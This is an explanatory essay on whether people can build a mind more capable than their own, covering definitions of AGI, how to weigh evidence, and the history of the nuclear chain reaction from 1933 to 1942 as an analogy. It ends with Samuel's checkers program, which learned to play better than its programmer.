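# Can humans design a mind more capable than their own, and what evidence would settle it?

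## What the question means and what could answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Some of its founders wondered early on whether such machines could do it better than anyone alive. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) noted that engines had for a century supplied far more physical power than human muscle, and he hoped to show that other machines could exceed the brain in the same way. He called them "possible in the sense that their building can start today".

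Seventy years later, experts still disagree widely. In September 2026, MIT professor Max Tegmark said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that what was new was how close people were to being outsmarted. In the same article, Santa Fe Institute professor Melanie Mitchell said today's systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people answering different questions or meaning different things by "intelligence", "mind" and "design".

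### Possible, feasible, soon

A mind more capable than a human one is possible in principle unless a law of physics or mathematics rules it out. Whether people can build one in practice depends on the knowledge, time, money and materials they can get. Any forecast of whether they will build one soon also depends on what they choose to do.

If people will soon build a mind more capable than their own, then they can build one, which means no law of nature forbids it. The reverse does not follow. Such a mind may be physically possible but always too expensive to build, or people may be able to afford it and still not build it because a war or government prevents them.

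In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that machines of human level will come "before long, absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that keeps a capable agent from using its capacity to make intelligent systems, such as disaster, lack of interest or active prevention. If a ban on the research succeeded, a forecast of superhuman machines would therefore be false, but this would not show that engineers were unable to build them.

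Chalmers lists several predictions, including two whose dates have passed. The statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intellect by 2000. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected runaway machine intelligence by 2021, though he later dropped that estimate. These misses count against the forecasts, and somewhat against the forecasters, but they are very weak evidence about what physics permits.

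### What "mind" and "design" mean here

John Searle published the best-known philosophical objection to thinking machines in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in *The Chinese Room Argument*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back symbols that correctly answer the questions, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

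Critics commonly reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. The debate has continued for over four decades.

We can ask what machines can do without settling that dispute. The thought experiment grants that the room gives the right answers, and Searle aimed it at the view that running a program amounts to understanding. He did not hold that no machine can think; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he took brains to be machines. So if "mind" means what a system can do, the Chinese room leaves open whether humans can design one more capable than their own. Chalmers stipulates that meaning and notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would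 transform the world whether or not they were conscious. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris likewise held in its 2023 account of general AI that performance matters, not the process behind it.

Inner workings still matter as evidence. Two systems may give the same correct answer, one by working it out and the other by recalling it, and then perform differently on a question whose answer the second has not stored.

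"Design" here means that people set out to make a capable system and choose the procedure that makes it. Parents who have a child cleverer than themselves have not designed a mind in this sense. Chalmers describes biological reproduction as the standard current method of creating human-level intelligence, but observes that it is not obviously a method anyone can extend, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children.

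The designers of a mind need not write down how it thinks. In an ordinary program, an engineer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. A neural network instead does this by arithmetic on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Engineers decide how the numbers connect, which examples or tasks to use, how to measure error, and what rule will adjust each number to reduce that error. A computer then applies the rule a vast number of times. This process, called training, determines what the finished network does. Engineers do not write the steps the network follows to answer a given question, and in most cases they could not state them.

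In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that designing such a machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Yet he also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and Good (1962) was willing to leave some of the design to the machines, which would suggest how they should communicate with one another. Chalmers (2010) doubted that direct programming would be the successful route, but left open machine learning, artificial evolution and neuron-by-neuron brain simulation.

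If designing a mind requires understanding how minds work, as a watchmaker understands a watch, then our ignorance of the brain is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can build a more capable one. Progress would then depend on how fast neuroscience and psychology advance. It is also unclear whether a mind could understand the design of something more capable than itself, but this is less worrying than it sounds, since people build airliners that no single engineer fully understands.

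If design does not require understanding, the familiar remark that nobody knows what intelligence is becomes a much weaker argument that it cannot be built. Builders then need only a procedure that finds capable systems and a way to recognise them. But they cannot tell from a network's design what it will be able to do, so they have to test it, which is why so much of the dispute is about tests.

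### AGI and superintelligence

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that such a machine could design better machines in turn. Chalmers quotes the passage in full. Good's definition compares the machine with each person individually, including the best person at each activity. Tegmark's illustration for CBS News, a system smarter than all eight billion people combined, sets a much higher bar.

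Most people now use the word superintelligence for what Good had in mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt work on it, describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted by CBS News. Chalmers sets a higher bar, reserving the word for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person AI+. A mind could therefore be more capable than our own without being a superintelligence in his sense.

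Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, is a lower target than a mind more capable than our own. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. People disagree about where the threshold for AGI lies, and a DeepMind team proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the levels: "competent" means performing as well as the median skilled adult across most tasks, "expert" means the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. The team rates narrow systems separately, and classes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a narrow system at the virtuoso level.

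Other definitions of AGI require different levels of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility of a well-educated adult and tries to score it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions, including one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is nearly what others call superintelligence.

Definitions of AGI vary so much that one person can say it has arrived while another says it is far off, and both may be describing the same systems accurately. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" general intelligence in machines already exists, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, describing their paper, lists its three tiers of evidence: basic conversation;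 expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans make. Chen and his colleagues think current language models have cleared the first two tiers, and they do not require AGI to exceed people at all. Their argument, if correct, shows that machines match people at a great many things but leaves open whether machines can surpass them.

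*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions, credits the DeepMind ladder with being explicit but points out that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision still depend on the laboratory that wrote it.

### Whether there is any scale to be higher on

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has no single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He suggests trying to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic and useless for everything else. On this view, engineers will keep producing minds that are better than ours at some things and worse at others.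 Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney were still making this objection in 2026, when The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quoted them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, grants that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that this doesn't rule out one mind being more capable than another overall. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting for accuracy and hitting for power. Every major-league center fielder is far better at the position than the post's author because he is better at each of these skills.

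Suppose we score two minds on each ability that matters. Mind A dominates mind B if A does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't require us to decide how much memory is worth how much imagination. Many pairs will remain unranked, as Kelly says, but some can be ranked, and for those "more capable" has a plain meaning.

The list of abilities is the weak point. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post said that everyone knows roughly what skills a center fielder needs, and asked whether anyone understands the components of intelligence as well. I think the list has to leave some abilities out. If every ability counted, humans would not be more capable than squirrels, because squirrels are better with acorns, and few people would accept that. This is why careful definitions of superintelligence are worded to cover "essentially all" tasks, and why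 people can disagree in good faith about whether a given gap matters.

Kelly's factual claim is stronger than the charge of meaninglessness. Kelly argues that all design involves trade-offs, so no single entity will do everything better than we do. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A skull limits a brain in ways that a data centre does not limit a program, and a general system can use a calculator when it needs one. Only evidence will show whether engineers can build such an entity. If they do, Princeton CITP expects machines to overtake people gradually, on one dimension after another.

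### What kinds of evidence there are

The simplest way to show that something is possible is to produce an example, which is called an existence proof. Human brains show that matter can form a mind of human ability, but it takes further argument to show that matter can form a better mind, or that engineers can make a mind.

A proof that humans cannot build such a mind would settle the question, but only for the kinds of system the proof covers. Chalmers argues that the arguments of J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose show at most that certain sorts of computation cannot do what the brain does, and that engineers would still be free to build another sort of machine.

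Most of the evidence people have is weaker than a proof. One way to get such evidence is to name a test before any machine has passed it, and then wait. Naming the test first prevents enthusiasts from choosing whatever a machine happened to do well, and sceptics from deciding after a machine passes that the task never required intelligence.

Track records are also evidence. Chalmers concedes that the history of AI includes a long series of hopeful predictions followed by disappointment, and that these failures should shift our prior beliefs, though he still thought the balance favoured eventual success. Expert opinion is another source of evidence, but it is only about as reliable as the experts' record on similar questions, and it depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys commonly ask about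 machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The dates experts give in response are therefore not estimates of when superintelligence will arrive.

### How far a result should move anyone

For evidence short of proof, what counts is how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. That quotient is the likelihood ratio. To use it, express an opinion as odds and multiply:

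odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has broad, human-like ability and a 90% chance that it is a narrow system with good preparation, which gives odds of 1 to 9. The system then passes a professional exam whose past papers have been public for years. A broad system would pass 95% of the time, and a narrow one trained on the old papers would pass 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of broad ability from 10% to just under 12%.

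Suppose instead that the test consists of unfamiliar problems nobody could have drilled for, and that a broad system would pass 60% of the time and a narrow one only 3%. A broad system is now 20 times as likely to pass as a narrow one, so a pass raises the odds that the system is broad to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. The second test is harder for both kinds of system, but passing it is stronger evidence because their pass rates differ so much.

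A pass on the exam was weak evidence because a narrow system could easily have passed too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a more general argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. Benchmarks measure skill, and a system with enough training data can become skilled without any general power of reasoning. Failure on the same exam would have been more informative. With the invented numbers, a broad system fails 5% of the time and a narrow one 20%, so a failure is a quarter as likely from a broad system, and the probability that the system is broad drops below 3%.

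The arithmetic also shows that complete certainty is a mistake, because no evidence can change the mind of someone who puts the chance of a superhuman machine at exactly zero or exactly one. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as data come in. Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence could have moved him from zero.

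In real disputes people have to estimate the percentages, and they disagree most about how often a narrow system would pass. The likelihood ratio also depends on which claims are being compared. The lack of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was to be expected both if such machines are impossible and if they are possible but very hard to build, so the likelihood ratio between those two views was close to 1.

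## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Writers who think superhuman machines may arrive sooner than most experts expect often point to nuclear energy. In September 1933 the world's leading nuclear physicist dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Nine years later a reactor was running under the stands of a football field in Chicago. For more than five of those years, though, the doubters were right about every method anyone had proposed. Given what people knew at the time, his dismissal looks less like the great man's mistake it is usually made out to be.

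### Rutherford and the energy balance

Ernest Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. On 11 September 1933, according to Today in Science History, he told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

Reports of Rutherford's exact words differ. The Times version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, reads as a general verdict on atomic power, and as a forecast it was wrong. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which he limited himself to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. With that limit, his statement was correct in 1933.

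He was comparing the energy put in with the energy released. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired positively charged protons at lithium and split its nucleus in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, many times what the proton carried. But a nucleus is tiny and also positively charged, so almost every proton missed or bounced away. In a 1936 lecture Rutherford estimated that about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the beam takes about six million times as much energy as the reactions release. Europhysics News (2011) makes the same point in support of the remark, which it says is true of single reactions and fails only for a chain reaction.

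The historian John Jenkin argues, in a passage that Backreaction quotes, that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear transformations might someday matter to the nation's defence.

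Badash and colleagues report other evidence that fits Jenkin's thesis badly. Rutherford had earlier told an old friend not to worry, since if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In the 1936 lecture he told a public audience that neutrons, which have no charge, opened up new possibilities if someone could produce slow ones using little energy. Someone trying to hide those possibilities would be unlikely to mention them in public. The simpler reading is that he meant what he said about protons and kept an open mind about neutrons. If Jenkin is right, however, the moonshine remark is poor evidence of what the best-informed expert believed.

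Other physicists were divided. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University agreed with Rutherford in the newspapers. Ernest Lawrence in Berkeley, who was building better particle accelerators, called it "purely a matter of marksmanship", though he was unsure of success. In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more we learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems". In 1934 Lev Landau had given the most useful answer, because he identified what physicists still needed to find out. He said that atomic power did look like science fiction with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons would be enough if it released more neutrons. Nobody knew then whether such a reaction existed.

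### Szilard's idea and five years of failure

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, by Herbert Anderson, who later worked with both men, recounts that Szilard was crossing Southampton Row when it occurred to him that an element might emit two neutrons when one neutron split it. Each reaction would then supply the projectiles for the next, so experimenters would not have to fire 100 million projectiles to get one hit.

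Szilard also took Rutherford a version of the idea that used charged particles and combined two reactions already known at the Cavendish. Rutherford knew how rarely those reactions occurred, and Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues think this rebuff may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, whereas Anderson places the neutron idea before the rebuff.

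In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent that set out the laws of a neutron chain reaction. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy cities, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had no reactor and no material to make one from, but his candidate was beryllium. In a recording for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller explains that inaccurate atomic weights at the time made beryllium's last neutron seem very loosely bound. Szilard tried beryllium, but it didn't work because it is stable.

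Indium failed too, and in the last days of 1938 Szilard wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He was the one person who had taken the chain reaction seriously for five years, and he turned out to be right about the mechanism, but he was ready to move on. He had spent little beyond his own time on it, partly because he could not interest British physicists in testing the elements one by one. Anyone who judged the idea by its results at that point would have sided with Rutherford.

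### The discovery of fission

Researchers found the missing fact while looking for something else. Starting in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced several new radioactive substances. Meitner and Frisch (1939) recall in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that chemists always assumed these substances were close to uranium in the periodic table, because no one had seen a nucleus lose more than a small fragment.

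In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann tried to separate what they took to be radium from the barium they had used to carry it. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. Barium has a nucleus a little over half as heavy as uranium's, so the uranium must have broken into two large pieces. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how the nucleus had split. A uranium nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and an incoming neutron can stretch it until the positive charges at the two ends push it apart. They calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few for a chemical reaction between atoms. Frisch detected the fragments in January 1939.

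Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, stresses that nobody had predicted fission, whereas theorists predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before anyone found them. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer heard about fission from Luis Alvarez and gave him a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the fission pulses on an oscilloscope, and within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons.

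Szilard changed his mind just as quickly. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, he wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss on 25 January about the sensational news from Germany. The next day he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his request about the patent.

### Fermi's ten percent

Fission released energy, but a chain reaction also needed spare neutrons, and Anderson says that "nothing known then guaranteed the emission of neutrons". Fermi, who had by then moved to Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him around 1 February 1939 to keep uranium research secret from Germany.

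*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the exchange that followed. Rabi asks what Fermi meant, and Fermi says that a chain reaction is a remote possibility. When Rabi presses him for a number, Fermi says 10 percent. Rabi replies that this is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

Fermi's estimate of 10 percent was low but not foolish if it covered the whole sequence from emitted neutrons to a working reaction. It looks much worse as an estimate of whether fission emits any neutrons at all, which is how Szilard remembered it. Fermi had reason to go higher, because heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the two pieces of a uranium nucleus start with too many. He had pointed this out himself at a conference in Washington a few days earlier. But even if fission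 did emit neutrons, there might be too few of them, or other atoms might absorb them. Frisch at first concluded that uranium deposits could not exist if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, the same argument Rutherford had made about the ancient planet.

Rabi did not dispute the number, but he objected to treating it as a reason to do nothing. Fermi had in fact given Anderson a list of experiments on 29 January to run at once. But he resisted secrecy, which would have required physicists to give up their habit of open publication. Szilard used to say that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

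The measurements took about two months. Szilard borrowed money from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which he and Walter Zinn used to fire slow neutrons at uranium. They saw fast neutrons come out. Fermi's group and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris also found extra neutrons. The groups estimated an average of 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission; the correct figure is about 2.5. Fermi then agreed to delay publication, but Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and within days government officials in Germany and Britain were trying to secure uranium.

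### What the multiplication factor measures

A chain reaction sustains itself only if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is at least 1. k is smaller than the number of neutrons each fission releases, because some neutrons escape through the surface and atoms absorb others without splitting. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons on average, 40 percent of them must split another nucleus for k to reach 1.

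If every fission in one generation causes k in the next, then:

fissions in generation n = fissions at the start × kⁿ

Suppose a reactor begins with 1,000 fissions.

| Generation | k = 0.99 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | about 145,000 |
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 | about 21 million |

The two reactors differ by 2 percent in k. In the first, the reaction dies out after about 100,000 fissions. In the second, it keeps growing until something lowers k. A generation in a graphite reactor lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so the table covers about one second. People can control a reactor because a small share of the neutrons come out seconds late, and when k is only slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without them. A bomb needs k well above 1. In Teller's example for Web of Stories, each fission causes two more, so the number of fissions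 grows a thousandfold after ten steps and a millionfold after twenty.

Researchers could measure k, the neutron multiplication factor, to see how far they were from a self-sustaining chain reaction, even though the energy output would have shown almost no progress until k passed 1.

Fermi and Szilard packed uranium oxide into long tin cans and counted neutrons by the radioactivity they produced in a manganese solution. Slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones, so a chain reaction needed a material to slow them down. The experiment showed that hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, and they chose graphite instead. Szilard estimated that enough graphite for a test would cost about $10,000, more than he could hope to get from any university. After Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had written to President Roosevelt,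 the government agreed to provide $6,000, despite an army colonel's objection that morale, not weapons, wins wars.

In September 1941, after a further grant of $40,000, Fermi's team had a column of graphite and uranium oxide eleven feet high. They measured k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, as 0.87. At that value, 1,000 fissions dwindle to about one after 50 generations. The column could not sustain a chain reaction, but Anderson recalls that the team knew purer materials, a better arrangement and denser uranium would raise k.

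### Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD report

Even if a reactor was possible, there were still good reasons to doubt that anyone could build a bomb. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and therefore very hard to separate from it. In April 1939 Bohr said it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". Szilard himself thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. Badash and colleagues report that by the autumn Britain was close to abandoning uranium research.

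By the spring of 1940 Frisch was in Birmingham, where he and Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist, estimated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their memorandum put the critical mass, the smallest amount in which k reaches 1, at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. Nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so they had to estimate it, and their estimate was much too high.

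Their conclusion survived the error because earlier guesses had run to tons. An aeroplane could carry either 600 grams or 50 kilograms, so the bomb was a practical weapon at both figures. The error still mattered for the cost, since engineers have to separate every kilogram atom by atom. The underestimate was lucky for the project, because a correct calculation might have persuaded fewer people.

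The British government set up the MAUD Committee under the physicist George Thomson to check the work. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable. It estimated that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a separation plant would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee was right that a bomb would work, but its cost estimate was far too low. The United States eventually spent around $2 billion on the whole project, including a second route through plutonium, and had its first bombs in the summer of 1945.

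The findings also reached Washington, where most members of the government's uranium committee had doubted that atomic power would arrive in time for the war. On 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, the National Defense Research Committee announced an all-out effort, although the best measured value of k was still below 1.

### The Chicago reactor

Fermi's group moved to the University of Chicago in 1942. Between September and November they built and measured as many as 16 small piles of graphite and uranium to find the best spacing and test each batch of material. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, then let them build the full reactor in a squash court under the football stands, in the middle of the city. He did not ask the university's president, because he reasoned that the president could not judge the hazard and could only have said no, which Compton thought would have been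 the wrong answer.

Two crews stacked the pile in shifts from 16 November. They locked strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside it to hold k down. At the end of each shift someone measured the neutron activity, and Fermi used the reading to estimate how large the pile would have to be. Anderson finished the 57th layer during the night of 1 December. He knew from the neutron count that the pile would start if he pulled out the last strip, but Fermi had made him promise not to.

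On the morning of 2 December Fermi had a colleague draw out the last strip in stages. Before each stage he used a pocket slide rule to predict how much the neutron count would rise, then compared the prediction with the measurement. At the final stage the counter's clicks merged into a roar, the team switched to a chart recorder, and Fermi announced that the pile had gone critical. Its k was about 1.0006. He let it run for a few minutes and shut it down.

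By then the earlier evidence was strong enough that the result surprised nobody in the room. But it did convince Crawford Greenewalt of the du Pont company, who was watching, that du Pont should build the plutonium reactors. The company completed $750 million worth of construction in about two years. Szilard recalled, in an interview that the American Institute of Physics holds, that after the crowd left he shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind.

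### How far the comparison with AI holds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, discusses Fermi's estimate in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. Pascal's Wager is the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should govern how we live. Yudkowsky rejects it, but he observes that people sometimes call a chance tiny when it is not, as Fermi did.

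The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws two lessons. A person can sometimes see that a technology is possible before almost everyone else does, and even a great expert's first reactions are a poor guide to drastic change. Its history is a little too simple, because it goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" and leaves out the five years, two failed elements and discovery of fission in between. It also describes Fermi as a sceptic almost until the reactor ran, but Anderson remembers him saying "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction" when others at Columbia turned to separating uranium-235.

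Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to show how fast a problem can go from seeming impossible to being solved. By his account it took less than a day, from Rutherford's speech to Szilard's walk. Szilard did have the idea that quickly, but his first material did not work, and he could not have known in 1933 that any material would.

UnHerd argues that an educated person in the 1930s who heard Rutherford and his former collaborator Frederick Soddy disagree should have been very uncertain and a bit scared. It argues the same for AI today, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of human extinction and Yann LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". That seems right, but a layperson could have done slightly better by checking what Rutherford's reasoning covered, which was about protons and barely addressed neutrons.

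One objection to all these uses of this history is that people remember the ideas that worked. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the claim, other laboratories could not reproduce it, and people don't cite it as evidence that experts are too cautious. Early nuclear research also produced ideas that failed and were forgotten. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles, and in 1933 Arno Brasch of Berlin hoped to capture lightning on a Swiss mountain to power his particle beam.

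Suppose, with invented numbers, that eminent experts dismiss 90 percent of the radical ideas that will fail and 60 percent of those that will succeed. A dismissal then multiplies an idea's odds of success by 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or two thirds, lowering a 10 percent chance to about 7 percent. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is a single case, and it bears only on how often experts dismiss ideas that succeed. To estimate how often they dismiss ideas that fail, we would have to count the failures too. Defenders of the analogy can reply that they meant it to show only that an expert's scorn is no excuse for ignoring superhuman AI, not that superhuman AI is likely. On these numbers they would be right, but the initial 10 percent estimate has to rest on other evidence.

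A more serious difference is that the physicists had a theory and a number to measure. By 1941 they knew that k had to reach 1, that it stood at 0.87, and roughly what would raise it. AI researchers can measure test scores, but no theory predicts which score, if any, marks the point where a system becomes more capable than people in general. The closest parallel to k might be how much AI systems speed up the building of better ones, but that is much harder to measure.

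But physicists had no k to measure until 1939. In 1933 nobody could have said how far away a chain reaction was, and even in 1940 two excellent theorists got the critical mass wrong by a factor of more than 80. The lack of a theory also weakens the case that machines will never surpass us. Rutherford could say that his method used millions of times more energy than it released, but people who make that case today usually have no such calculation. So this objection is a strong reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, including the forecast that nothing will happen.

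Szilard's idea also depended on a discovery that nobody foresaw. His patent would have been useless if uranium nuclei did not split, or released only one neutron when they did. Whether this weakens the analogy depends on what one thinks AI still lacks. AI is where the chain reaction was in 1941 if engineers can reach superhuman ability by improving existing methods, but where it was in 1934 if they need an idea as unexpected as fission, which no one could date in advance. Experts disagree about which it is. Szilard's early thinking was useful either way, because he and Landau had already described the property a material would need. He therefore knew what to measure within days of hearing about fission, and the reactor followed in less than four years.

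The last difference favours AI. In the 1930s nobody knew of a chain reaction anywhere on Earth, and both Rutherford and Frisch took that as evidence that one was impossible. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. This is a good reply, though chain reactions had in fact occurred in nature, and the evidence was still in the ground. In 1972, 30 years after physicists built the first reactor, French scientists found that uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, contained too little uranium-235. They concluded that a natural reactor had consumed the missing uranium-235 about two billion years ago, when it made up around 3 percent of natural uranium, enough for a chain reaction with ordinary water.

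With minds, the order is reversed, since people knew of brains long before anyone tried to build a thinking machine. But brains show only that human ability is possible, so AI researchers have no more evidence about whether a better mind is possible than Szilard had about a chain reaction in 1933.

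## Game programs that beat the people who wrote them

An old argument holds that nobody can design a mind more capable than their own, because a machine does only what its maker knows how to tell it to do. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning readers not to exaggerate what that one machine could do, but later writers treated her remark as a limit on all machines.

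In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered two versions of the objection. The first is that machines never do anything new. He doubted that people could show their own original work was more than the growth of what others had taught them. The second is that machines never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him because he had not fully worked out what they would do. People wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, but many people know the rules of chess and still play badly.

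A program can surprise its author just by having a bug, so surprise is weak evidence that it is more capable than its author. In 1952 Ashby asked a harder question in the title of a paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" The editor of *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* summarises his answer: a machine that can use information from its own experience may come to show more design than its designer put in. The extra design then comes from the environment, as it also does in people. A critic who raises this as an objection concedes that the maker's knowledge is not the limit.

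Ashby's later paper on intelligence amplifiers explains how a small choice can set off a larger one. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to ring makes a choice of one bit. A secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a programmer can choose a rule for picking moves, and a computer can apply it to far more positions than the programmer could look at.

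### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a checkers program in his spare time. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of play.

No computer could examine every possible game, so Samuel's program looked only a limited number of moves ahead, usually at least three and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Suppose one move leads to a position worth +8 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +3 or +2. The program chooses the second, because a competent opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −5.

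Each score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + …

Each term t compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as mobility, and its weight w sets how much that feature counts. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not know the right weights, and for some terms he did not know whether the feature was good or bad.

The program found the weights by comparing its direct score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, which is more reliable. If the look-ahead score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so it gave more weight to the terms that had favoured that position. If the look-ahead score was lower, it did the reverse. It also replaced terms that seemed useless with others from the reserve list.

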